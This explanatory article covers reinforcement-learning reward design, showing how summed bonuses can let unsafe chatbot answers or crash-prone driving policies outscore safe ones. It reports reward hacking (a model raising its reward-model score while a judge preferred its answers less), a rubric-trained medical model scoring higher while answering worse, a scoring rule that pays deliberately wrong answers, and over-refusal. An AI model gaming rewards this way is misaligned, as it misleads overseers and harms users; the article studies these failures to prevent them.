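# Reward floors and penalty ordering: keeping unsafe outputs below safe ones in reinforcement learning

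## What rewards, bonuses and penalties do in training

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something, a scoring rule turns the result into a number, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually combines several measures. For example, a chatbot's score may add bonuses for helpfulness and good style, then subtract a penalty for unsafe content. An unsafe answer with enough bonuses can then score higher than a safe answer with few. Penalty ordering is the problem of designing the score so that this cannot happen. One tool for this is a reward floor, which sets a minimum score for safe outputs.

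Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat learning to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment the thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on the reading. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network that gives a probability for each possible action. The *reward* is the score for one step, such as 1 point for each minute within a degree of the target. An *episode* is one complete run, such as a single night, and the *return* is the total reward over the episode. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random and the temperature fluctuates. Over many episodes, training shifts the policy towards actions that brought a higher return, and the thermostat learns to heat the room when it is cold.

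Later rewards often count for less. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. If each step lasts a minute and γ is 0.99, a point that arrives in an hour is worth about 0.55 of a point now.

A second term can account for the owner's fuel bill by subtracting 0.2 points for each minute of heating. If the heater must run half the time to hold the temperature, a warm room still earns a net 0.9 points a minute, and the policy hardly changes. With a penalty of 3 points, the same warm room loses half a point a minute while an unheated cold room scores zero, so the best policy leaves the heater off all night. The learning algorithm is working correctly, but the larger penalty ranks a cold room above a warm one. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that any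 such score creates a ranking over policies, and that even a perfect learning algorithm can do no better than the ranking it works from.

### One answer or many steps

Chatbot training is usually simpler than the thermostat example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an episode consists of one prompt, one answer from the model and one score for the whole answer. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout. The model writes its answer piece by piece, but as Lambert explains, the algorithm treats all the pieces as a single action, and implementations usually set γ to 1, which turns off discounting. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the answer. The reward and the return are therefore the same number, so comparing the scores of two answers is enough to show which one the training favours.

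Language models that work as agents, searching the web or running code over many steps, are again in the same situation as the thermostat. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two cases. In its formula, an agent receives a task reward on completion, smaller sub-rewards for progress (such as passing a software test), and 0 at every other step. Training maximises the discounted sum of these rewards.

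The number of steps affects the total reward as much as the size of any one bonus or penalty. A progress bonus of 0.1 earned on each of thirty steps adds up to 3 points before discounting, which is more than a single penalty of 2 takes away. An agent can also break a rule halfway through a task and keep earning bonuses afterward.

### Where the scores come from

The oldest way to set rewards is to write a formula by hand. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 had terms rewarding the manner of driving as well as the outcome. These terms rewarded behaviour such as keeping near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. Language-model training also uses hand-written terms, mostly for things that a short program can check. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models to write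 long factual answers, deducts 1 point when an answer lacks the required format. Its length term is 0 up to a threshold, then falls linearly to −1 at the maximum length and stays there.

No short program can check whether an answer is helpful. For that, designers train a second network, the *reward model*, on human comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, give the usual mathematics. If the reward model scores the answers R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

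1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

and training adjusts R until the predictions fit the choices people made. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of 2 points to 88%. Only the gap enters the formula. Add 100 to every score and the predictions stay the same, so a learned reward has no natural zero, and nothing in the formula caps how high an attractive answer can go. That is awkward for anyone who later wants to subtract a penalty large enough to cancel it.

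What a reward model learns also depends on which quality people were judging. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a user wants help becoming a serial killer. One response refuses and the other starts on a plan. The plan should be rated higher for helpfulness, because it does more of what the user requested, while the refusal should be rated higher for harmlessness. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons will therefore tend to score the plan higher, which is correct as a measure of helpfulness.

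A *grader model* is a language model that reads an answer and applies written rules to it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety policy at OpenAI into yes-or-no propositions, such as that the answer contains a short apology, refuses, or criticises the user. The grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is the score from an ordinary reward model plus a weighted sum of numbers computed from those probabilities.

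To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers to a prompt that the chatbot ought to refuse: an ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and one with the disallowed content. They searched for weights that would score the better answer in every pair at least 1 point higher. The reward model alone, trained only on helpfulness, had not ranked ideal refusals, clumsy refusals and disallowed content. With the rule terms added, the scores followed the intended order. This result depends on a competent grader, though. On 518 answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the smallest grader they tried averaged 44% accuracy and the largest 94%.

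### Why the terms end up in one sum

Designers sometimes add terms because the reward they care about arrives too rarely. Much of a drive's value, for example, is clear only at the end, when the car has or hasn't reached its destination, and by then it is hard to tell which of several thousand small movements deserve the credit. A *shaping term* is an extra bonus or penalty that guides learning before that final reward arrives. Some shaping is harmless, and Knox and colleagues point to a small literature on methods that provably don't change which policies are best. Such a guarantee preserves the main reward's ranking even if that ranking is bad.

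Sparse feedback is probably a weaker reason to add extra rewards when training chatbots. RLHF also gives a score only at the end of the answer, but *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes RLHF's success partly to human feedback being informative even when it is sparse.

Designers combine reward terms mainly because they want several things at once. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and passenger comfort, and their list is far from complete. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* mainly targets factual accuracy, but training on accuracy alone might produce text that nobody wants to read, so it also uses a general reward model and terms for format and length. Most RLHF also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from.

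The algorithm needs a single number for each sampled answer. REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods of this type, subtracts a baseline from the answer's reward and changes the answer's probability in proportion to the difference. If an answer has several separate scores, someone has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another, and the weights in the sum express that decision.

Designers can easily make the decision without noticing. *OmniSapiens* (2026), which trains a model to interpret social behaviour, scores each response as 0.8 times task accuracy, plus 0.2 times a format bonus, plus 0.75 times a length penalty. A short, correctly formatted answer gets 1 if it is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. If the length penalty can reach −1, as the similar one in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* does, then a correct answer that runs far too long and misses the format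 gets 0.05, less than the wrong one. The designers might accept that ranking, but the three weights produce it whether or not anyone intended it.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists combining several goals into one number among the field's limitations, because it hides trade-offs that a real car must handle separately. Dai and colleagues object that people have to set the weights between helpfulness and harm by hand, which makes it hard to adapt a system quickly to a new use.

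### Inversion and separation

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), an OpenAI paper on a method used for GPT-5, discusses a user who asks a chatbot which battery, wiring and current will set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The paper uses this kind of question because it could come from someone who works with fireworks or from someone who intends harm. OpenAI's older o3 model answered it in full. GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to the safety standards for professional displays and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. When the researchers asked o3 the question more bluntly, it gave a one-sentence apology and no help.

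So the chatbot can give a full unsafe answer, a safe partial answer or a curt refusal. A *violation* is an output that breaks the rule the designer wants to come first, and here only the full answer is one. (In practice someone has to draw that line. Yuan and colleagues grade safety on a scale from 0 to 1, with values in between for borderline cases.) Suppose the reward gives up to 1 point for helpfulness and up to 0.5 for style, and takes away 1 point for a violation. These figures are invented:

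| Answer | Helpfulness | Style | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Full unsafe answer | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Curt refusal | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The partial answer, which most people would want, scores highest, but the full, unsafe answer scores higher than the refusal. A designer who checked only the top of the table might miss this. It is an *inversion*, in which a violation scores higher than an output without one. Inversions matter because training can only compare answers that the model produces. If the model sometimes answers in full and sometimes refuses curtly, but has not yet produced the partial answer, this reward will push it towards answering in full.

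*Separation* is the property that rules inversions out: every violation scores below every output without one. For a given prompt,

highest score of any violation < lowest score of any safe output.

For a task with many steps, the same condition applies to the returns of whole episodes. Separation requires the lowest-scoring safe output to score above the highest-scoring violation. A reward can score refusals well above disallowed content on average and still score some disallowed outputs above some refusals. A tie between a violation and a safe output also breaks separation, although it is not an inversion.

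This distinction matters when reading published checks. Mu and colleagues measured an error rate, which was how often a flawed answer outscored the ideal one. They left out comparisons between two flawed answers, such as a clumsy refusal and disallowed content, so the error rate would not show an inversion like the one in the table. Their fitting step did include those pairs, and the overall distribution of scores looked right, but the fitting minimised the average shortfall over all pairs, which could leave some of them inverted.

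When a scoring rule is a plain sum, whether every violation scores below every safe output depends on how large the penalty is compared with the most the other terms can add up to. Other rules do not rely on the size of a penalty to keep this order.

Separation does not rank safe outputs, such as the partial answer and the curt refusal, against each other. A reward that gave the refusal 10 points, the partial answer 5 and the full unsafe answer 0 would satisfy the condition, but it would train a chatbot to refuse questions it could have answered safely, which is known as over-refusal. Yuan and colleagues want an unhelpful answer to score low even when it is safe, and Mu and colleagues rank a good refusal above a clumsy one. The reward needs terms that make these distinctions. In the table, these are the helpfulness and style bonuses, which also lift the full unsafe answer above the refusal.

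## How a sum of bonuses can outweigh a penalty

For a plain sum, the condition for separation takes one line of algebra. Let B be the total of every term except the violation penalty, and let P be the penalty. A safe output scores B and a violation scores B − P. The highest-scoring violation earns every bonus and gets B_max − P. The lowest-scoring safe output earns none and gets B_min. Every violation therefore scores below every safe output if

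B_max − P < B_min, which is the same as P > B_max − B_min.

The difference on the right is the *bonus range*, the gap between the highest and lowest totals that the other terms can reach. If P is larger than the bonus range, every unsafe output scores below every safe one. If P equals the bonus range, an unsafe output with the highest bonus total ties with a safe output with the lowest. If P is smaller, that unsafe output scores above the safe one.

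Suppose a chatbot's reward adds 0 to 1 point for helpfulness, 0 to 0.2 for format and 0 to 0.3 for a suitable length, and subtracts 1 point for a violation. The last column shows the same outputs with a penalty of 1.6.

| Output | Helpfulness | Format | Length | Score, P = 1 | Score, P = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Polished unsafe answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
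| Curt refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sloppy unsafe answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

The penalty P must exceed 1.5 because the bonuses have a combined range of 1.5. A penalty of 1 may look sufficient because it matches the largest single bonus, so an unsafe answer can't come out ahead on helpfulness alone. But tidy formatting and a suitable length, which have nothing to do with safety, can add another 0.5.

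Most pairs of safe and unsafe outputs are in the right order even when the penalty P is 1. An unsafe output outscores a safe one only if it earns over 1 point more in bonuses. The sloppy unsafe answer scores below every safe output, and the polished one outscores only safe outputs with less than 0.5 points in bonuses.

Terms that only subtract also widen the range, because it depends on the difference between each term's highest and lowest values. A length term that runs from −0.3 to 0 adds 0.3 to the range, the same as a bonus that runs from 0 to 0.3. A penalty for over-refusal also widens the range, because it lowers the score of the worst safe output.

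*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains models that handle text and images to ask for clarification before answering risky requests. Its reward adds w_s for a safe final answer, up to w_h for helpfulness and up to w_e for needing few clarifying questions, and subtracts w_o for refusing a harmless request. Adding w_s for safety ranks outputs exactly as subtracting w_s for a violation would. In early experiments with w_s close to w_o, the model swung between over-refusal and unsafe compliance. An efficiency bonus carried over from earlier work also discouraged clarification where the risk was highest. To fix these problems, the paper sets w_s far above w_o and keeps w_e small.

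That helps, but full separation requires w_s to exceed w_h + w_o + w_e. With illustrative weights of 1 for safety, 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.2 for over-refusal and 0.1 for efficiency, safety weighs five times as much as over-refusal. Yet a quick, helpful, unsafe answer scores 0.9 (0.8 + 0.1), while a slow, needless refusal scores 0.8 (1 − 0.2).

Operations researchers use the same condition. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) ranks schedules by how much work they complete and uses routing costs only to break ties. It does this in a single sum by multiplying the completed work time by a constant that is one more than a bound on the routing costs. The method works only if such a bound exists.

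### New bonuses and scores without a limit

Suppose a designer sets P at 1.6, and a colleague later adds a style bonus of up to 0.5, which raises the bonus range to 2.0. With the penalty unchanged, the polished unsafe answer can now score 0.4, while the curt refusal still scores 0. Computing P from the ranges of the other terms would avoid this, at least while those ranges are known.

The weight on a safety term can also overstate its effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) studies rewards in which a language model judges an answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria. Linear summing is still the default way to combine the scores. The paper shows that criteria with equal weights can contribute unequal amounts, because the gap between the judge's scores for meeting and failing a criterion is larger for some criteria than for others. If a safety criterion has a weight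 of 1.6, but the judge gives safe answers 0.9 and violations 0.2, the real penalty is 1.6 × 0.7, or 1.12, which is below the bonus range of 1.5. Some methods also adapt the weights during training, so a penalty that was large enough at the start may become too small.

Reward models pose a harder problem because their scores have no set limit. The preference formula from the previous section shows how large a lead in score a penalty can cancel. With P = 1.6 and no other bonuses, an accurate reward model will still score the unsafe answer higher after the penalty if people judging helpfulness alone would choose it over the refusal more than 83% of the time. At P = 5, the threshold is 99.3%. People may well be that unanimous when they compare a complete answer with a one-line apology purely for helpfulness.

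If the scores have no upper limit, no P is sufficient. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which designs agents that should obey norms, advises against violation penalties because, when reward is unbounded, they cannot guarantee that breaking a norm will never increase the agent's total reward. A network that reads texts of limited length has a highest score in principle, but finding it would mean checking every possible text.

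Designers can instead convert the reward model's score to a number in a fixed interval. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt from the new answer's score and put the difference through the preference formula. The result is a number between 0 and 1, the predicted chance that people prefer the new answer to the reference. If this number is used as the helpfulness term in the running example, any P above 1.5 is sufficient again.

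Their own aim was to prevent reward hacking, where a policy exploits flaws in the reward model to score higher without giving better answers. When they trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, on raw scores, the reward kept rising while a judge model chose its answers less and less often. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with a correction for length, the model trained on raw scores beat the model it started from 0.1% of the time, while the one trained on the squeezed score won 70.8% of the time.

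Limits alone did not produce that gain, since the win rate was 0% when Fu and colleagues clipped scores to within one standard deviation of the running average. Limits make it possible to calculate a large enough penalty, but the scores inside them can still be wrong. An upper limit alone also doesn't guarantee that safe answers score above violations. One transformation that Fu's group compared caps high scores but has no lower limit, so a bad enough safe answer could still score below a violation.

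### Correct averages and inverted extremes

A designer who compares only the average rewards of safe outputs and violations can miss individual violations that outscore safe outputs. In the running example with P = 1, suppose refusals average 0.4 and unsafe answers average 0.1. The polished unsafe answer still scores 0.5, above the curt refusal's 0.

Such extremes may be rare before training. But until the model produces the safe partial answer, training raises the probability of the polished unsafe answer as fast as that of a refusal with perfect format and length, because both score 0.5. The sloppy unsafe answers that held the average down become less likely, so the original average describes outputs that the model has largely stopped producing.

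*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents a similar failure in medical advice, where answers missed an essential point. A language model judged each answer against a rubric, and the reward was the weighted sum of the criteria met, with no separate penalty for unsafe content. Training raised the rubric score of the model Qwen3-4B from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

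The paper explains that a sum gives the same reward for a correct decision about urgent care as for a reminder to drink fluids, and the reminder is much easier to produce. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also warns that under a weighted sum, meeting extra criteria can make up for failing essential ones.

The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming an extra item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer that lost its main advice and gained a medical term would therefore score higher than the original. A designer could test a safety penalty in the same way, by adding bonus-earning features to known violations and checking whether those violations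 then score higher than poor but safe answers.

This is good evidence that a summed reward can favor offsetting penalties with bonuses, though the damage did not appear in every domain. Language models scored the answers on the physician criteria. When judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in dialogue and writing.

### When the worst pair can be ignored

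The condition covers every possible pair of outputs, but the scoring rules sometimes make the worst pair impossible. If the format check gives 0.2 to every grammatical output, and the system discards the rest, even the curt refusal scores 0.2. The reachable range shrinks to 1.3, so P = 1.4 is sufficient. Bonuses that conflict, such as one for completeness and one for extreme brevity, can also rule out the worst pair. In these cases the designer can work out the true B_max and B_min instead of adding up the limits of each term.

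The argument that the bad output is merely unlikely is weaker. RLHF usually penalises drift from the starting model using *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each output. If β is the weight on this penalty and R is an output's reward, the policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each output's original probability by e^(R/β), then rescales the results so that they total 1.

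At P = 1, the polished unsafe answer scores 0.5 more than the curt refusal. With β = 0.1, this multiplies its odds relative to the refusal by e^5, or about 148. Suppose the starting model has only these two options and writes one unsafe answer for every 99 refusals. The best policy under this reward would then write the unsafe answer 60% of the time with β = 0.1, and almost every time with β = 0.01. Fu and colleagues compared both settings, so neither is unusual.

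If the starting model wrote the unsafe answer once in a billion attempts, the policy at β = 0.1 would still write it only about once in seven million. A training run might never sample it, and an algorithm can't reinforce an output it hasn't sampled. The objection is reasonable for bizarre outputs when the KL penalty is strong, but a full answer to a dangerous question is usually ordinary prose. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Mu and colleagues found disallowed content in about 31% of answers from a model trained only for helpfulness.

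*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses how far the KL penalty protects against errors in the reward, which it treats as true value plus error. If the errors are independent of the true value and very large ones are rare enough (a *light-tailed* distribution), optimising the reward under a KL penalty improves the true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can reach arbitrarily high reward while barely differing from the starting model, by giving a few vastly overrated outputs slightly more often.

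Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and both looked light-tailed. For one of them, a search for high-scoring text found a gain of only about 1.9 points, from a sequence the language model would almost never write. This supports ignoring rare, extreme scores from today's reward models. However, Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of true value, and they expect future reward models could have heavier tails.

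### Fitting the weights to ranked answers

Researchers can also look for adequate weights by experiment, as OpenAI did in 2024 with Rule-Based Rewards. Written out, the total reward in that method is

R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here R_rm is the reward model's score, and each φ is one of the grader's probabilities. Some are probabilities that a single proposition is true of the answer, and others are probabilities that the answer belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The formula uses 20 of these probabilities for prompts that call for a firm refusal and 18 for prompts that the model should simply answer.

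For each of about 6,700 prompts, Mu and colleagues had a helpful-only model write the four ranked answers described in the previous section. They then chose the weights that minimised a *hinge loss*, the average over all ranked pairs of

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer)).

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better answer leads by 1 point. If it leads by only 0.4, the pair adds 0.6, and if the worse answer leads by 2 points, the pair adds 3. One pair in the wrong order by 2 points therefore adds as much to the loss as five pairs in the right order with leads of 0.4, so training may leave that pair in the wrong order to improve the other five.

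Before reinforcement learning, the researchers checked how often a flawed answer outscored the ideal one on held-out examples. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.28% of comparisons for prompts that required a firm refusal and 1.52% for prompts the model should answer. With the smallest grader, the rates were 5.2% and 32.7%. The check takes little compute, and about 300 prompts per category were enough to fit weights with a low error rate.

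The researchers then trained three large models and measured how many of each model's answers were free of disallowed content and how many safe requests it answered. The human-data model learned from people's ratings of both safety and helpfulness.

| Model | No disallowed content (human check) | Safe requests answered (human check) | No disallowed content (automated) | Safe requests answered (automated) |
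|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 87.0% | 97.8% |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.0% | 84.4% |
| Rule-based | 97.3% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |

The rule-based model best balanced safety with answering safe requests, as OpenAI reports. The human-data model was safer but refused about 15% of safe requests. The rule-based model's remaining violations don't prove that its reward ranked them too high, since a trained model can still produce unsafe outputs even when the reward ranks them last.

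The low error rate is evidence only about the answers tested. A helpful-only model wrote those answers on instruction, but during training the policy writes its own, and the algorithm reinforces whichever score highest. Even without that difference, finding no inversions in 1,000 test pairs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 0.3%, or about 300 inversions in 100,000 training pairs.

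Each φ lies between 0 and 1, so with fixed weights the rule terms can change the total by only a limited amount. The reward model's score has no set limit, so no fixed weights can meet the condition for every output.

The fitting procedure also favoured small weights. The researchers applied weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, at the strongest setting that did not raise the error rate on test answers. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that the rules should "not impact the final reward score more than needed", so that the reward model can still guide qualities such as writing style. Small weights are sensible for style, but they leave less margin for violations that look better than the test answers.

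In an appendix, Mu and colleagues tried setting the weights by hand. An ideal answer scored 1 point, an answer with minor style faults scored ⅓, an unacceptable or illogical answer scored −⅓, and an answer with disallowed content scored −1. Disallowed content therefore scored only 0.67 points below an unacceptable refusal, and the reward model could close that gap by rating the disallowed answer modestly higher. A second version multiplied every weight by ten, which widened the gap to 6.7 points.

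With the fitted weights, medium-sized models kept 94.5% of their answers free of disallowed content and answered 93.7% of safe requests. The hand-set weights gave 96.2% and 90.3%, and the tenfold version gave 98.6% and 87.7%. (These figures follow the appendix's text because its column headings appear to be swapped.) With standard errors of roughly 1 point, the small differences mean little. The tenfold weights did seem to improve safety but increase over-refusal, and they still did not remove every violation.

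OpenAI said it had used Rule-Based Rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use them in later models. In the 2025 announcement of GPT-5's safety training, Yuan and colleagues described Rule-Based Rewards as a GPT-4 method "to trade-off helpfulness and safety" and presented their own method as the next step. They explained that the newer reward gives truly unsafe content a score of zero, however helpful it is.

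*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) also builds on the rule-based style. It adds a safety score to a compliance score. On sensitive prompts, its published values seem to give 1.0 to an unsafe answer that complies and 0.5 to a safe refusal.

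## Published reward designs in which a violation paid better

The full formula in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* confirms the inversion on sensitive prompts, at least as published. The paper trains a chatbot to look up written safety rules when a request seems risky, and it scores each answer as

R = P_h × P_f × (R_s + R_c − P_r).

A judge model, Qwen3-Guard, assigns the safety score R_s and the compliance score R_c. P_r subtracts 0.4 points for each faulty look-up, such as one with an invalid tool name. P_h and P_f multiply the rest of the reward. P_h sets the reward to 0 if the chatbot claims to have made a look-up that it never made, and P_f penalises broken formatting.

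The training prompts are either harmful or "sensitive", meaning that they look risky but deserve an answer. One of the paper's examples of a harmless question that models refuse is how to beat one's wife at checkers. A safe answer earns 1.5 points on a harmful prompt and 0.5 on a sensitive one. Only sensitive prompts carry a compliance score, which is 1.0 for answering and 0 for refusing. With no faults in look-ups or formatting, the totals are:

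| Answer | Harmful prompt | Sensitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answer to the request | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe answer to the request | 0 | 1.0 |
| Safe refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The half-point inversion occurs only on sensitive prompts, since the order is correct on harmful ones. These totals are calculated from the formula. The inversion disappears if the training code gives the compliance score only to safe answers, a condition the paper does not mention.

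This may rarely matter, because a chatbot would have to produce something dangerous in reply to a harmless question. A harmful request mislabeled as "sensitive" would be a worse problem, since a full unsafe answer to it would earn 1.0. Sensitive prompts made up 2,500 of the 3,423 used in reinforcement learning.

The reported results show no problem in the trained models. The smallest one averaged 98.9% on the safety benchmarks, up from 65.7% for the original model, and refused 6.0% of harmless requests. But the paper measured safety and refusals on separate groups of benchmarks, so it does not report how often answers to the sensitive prompts were unsafe.

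Another experiment in the paper suggests that half a point is more than enough to change behaviour. The researchers thought the model was looking up rules too often, so they deducted 0.1 points for each look-up on sensitive prompts. In fewer than 50 training steps, the model stopped looking up rules on those prompts.

The simplest repair is to give the compliance score only when the judge finds the answer safe, which lowers the unsafe answer's reward from 1.0 to 0. Raising the safety score on sensitive prompts above 1.0 would also correct the order of the pair in the table. The total penalty for look-up faults would still need a limit, because four faults reduce the reward for a safe answer to a harmful prompt to −0.1, below that of an unsafe answer with no such faults.

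### A crash that outscores a parked car

Knox and colleagues looked for inversions in driving rewards by calculating the total each reward gives in two cases, one where the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one where it stays parked. They assumed that anyone with a stake would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain collision.

The survey covered 19 publications, and its researchers chose ten to reconstruct in detail, mostly by writing to the people who had published them. Nine of the ten had enough information to calculate both returns, and seven of those nine rewards scored the crash above the parked car. The survey's researchers did not calculate returns for the nine publications they hadn't reconstructed, but from reading them they expected a similar proportion to fail.

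The rewards differ in their terms, so an invented one is easier to follow. Suppose a car earns 100 points for each kilometre of progress and loses C points for a collision:

return = 100 × kilometres of progress − C × collisions.

On a trip of 2 km, the three possible outcomes score as follows.

| Outcome | C = 50 | C = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | 200 | 200 |
| Crashes halfway | 50 | −50 |
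| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |

With C at 50, the crash penalty is smaller than the points the car collected before the crash. Any C above 100 puts this pair in the right order. A longer trip needs a larger C, because the car collects more points before it crashes.

Knox and colleagues left out discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted later rewards in training. Discounting would worsen the problem in the invented example, because the collision comes after the progress and its penalty would therefore shrink more.

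The seven failures are in the reward formulas, and they do not show that any trained car learned to crash. Eight of the ten detailed papers used shaping terms, and only three of those eight reported the return of their trained policies. Without the return, it is hard to tell whether a car collides often because the reward encouraged collisions or because the algorithm failed to learn to avoid them.

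### Kilometres per collision

Driving a real car carries a risk of crashing, rather than a certainty. In their second test, Knox and colleagues therefore asked how often a car could crash before the reward would rank it below a parked one.

They add a third outcome, a successful trip, and look for the probability of success, p, at which driving and parking are worth the same:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

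where G is the return. In the invented example with C at 150, this becomes 0 = 200p − 50(1 − p), so p is 0.2. A car that crashes on four trips out of five scores the same as a parked car, and one that crashes on three out of five scores higher. So a reward can rank a certain crash correctly and still favour a car that usually crashes.

To compare rewards written for trips of different lengths, they convert p into a distance:

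kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip.

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, here 0.25, and the 0.5 is the half-trip driven before the crash. Multiplying their sum, 0.75, by the trip length of 2 km gives 1.5 km. The reward favours driving whenever the car covers more than 1.5 km per collision.

This simple reward gives 100 points per kilometre, so the distance is always C divided by 100. A designer who wanted at least 100,000 km between collisions would need a C of 10 million, about 100,000 times the penalty needed to make a guaranteed crash score below staying parked.

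For comparison, Knox and colleagues plotted estimated crash rates for human drivers in the United States, including legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than those teenagers. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they do would score higher by driving than by staying off the road.

The human figures are rough. They count only police-reported collisions, and the researchers calculated the drunk teenagers' rate by multiplying the risk for that age group by 37. But even if the human estimate is off by a few times, that error is small compared with a factor of 2,000. One of the nine rewards was written for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world standards should not apply to it.

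### The car that learns not to move

Light collision penalties have a practical argument in their favor. Early in training, a car crashes on almost every trip. If each crash subtracts 10 million points and standing still subtracts none, the algorithm will correctly learn to keep the car still. The car then gathers no driving experience and never gets good enough to score higher.

Knox and colleagues accept that a penalty can stop the car from moving, but they do not think the reward should change to prevent it. Whether a penalty has this effect depends on how well the car currently drives. A penalty light enough to keep an unskilled car moving is too light once the car drives competently, so the weight would have to rise as the car improved. But the reward is supposed to define the task, which stays the same however well the car drives.

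They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Alternatively, the designer can choose the true penalty in advance, begin training with a smaller one and raise it in stages. Because training ends on the true reward, the smaller early penalties don't change which policy is best. This seems right to me for the final reward, but it is a proposal, and someone still has to find a schedule that works.

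All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This may explain the light collision penalties, since a designer whose car stays still will tend to lower the penalty until it moves.

### A confidence score that favours wrong answers

In the next two cases, the violation is a wrong answer rather than a harmful one. The arithmetic is the same because the designer wants every correct answer to score higher than every wrong one and adds a second reward term for something else.

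Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. This doesn't penalize wrong guesses, and models trained this way tend to become overconfident. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. They add a reward term that scores the confidence with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the best average score to a model that reports its true chance of being right.

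Two well-known rules of this kind lead to very different rewards. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With the *Brier score*, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

With the *logarithmic score*, it is

R = 1 + ln q for a correct answer, and R = ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right and honestly reports a confidence of q = 0.5. Under the logarithmic rule, it gets 1 + ln 0.5, or 0.31, when it is right and ln 0.5, or −0.69, when it is wrong, for an average of −0.19. It would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting a confidence of 0, which earns ln 1, or 0.

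Under the Brier rule the honest answer gets 0.75 when right and −0.25 when wrong, an average of 0.25. The deliberately wrong answer again earns 0, so now the honest attempt scores higher. The same calculation for other chances of success gives these averages:

| Chance of being right, honestly reported | Logarithmic reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.31 | 0.06 |
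| 50% | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| 65% | about 0 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The Brier column is the square of the probability that the answer is right, so an answer more likely to be right always earns more. In the logarithmic column, an honest answer earns more than a deliberate error only when it is at least about 65% likely to be right.

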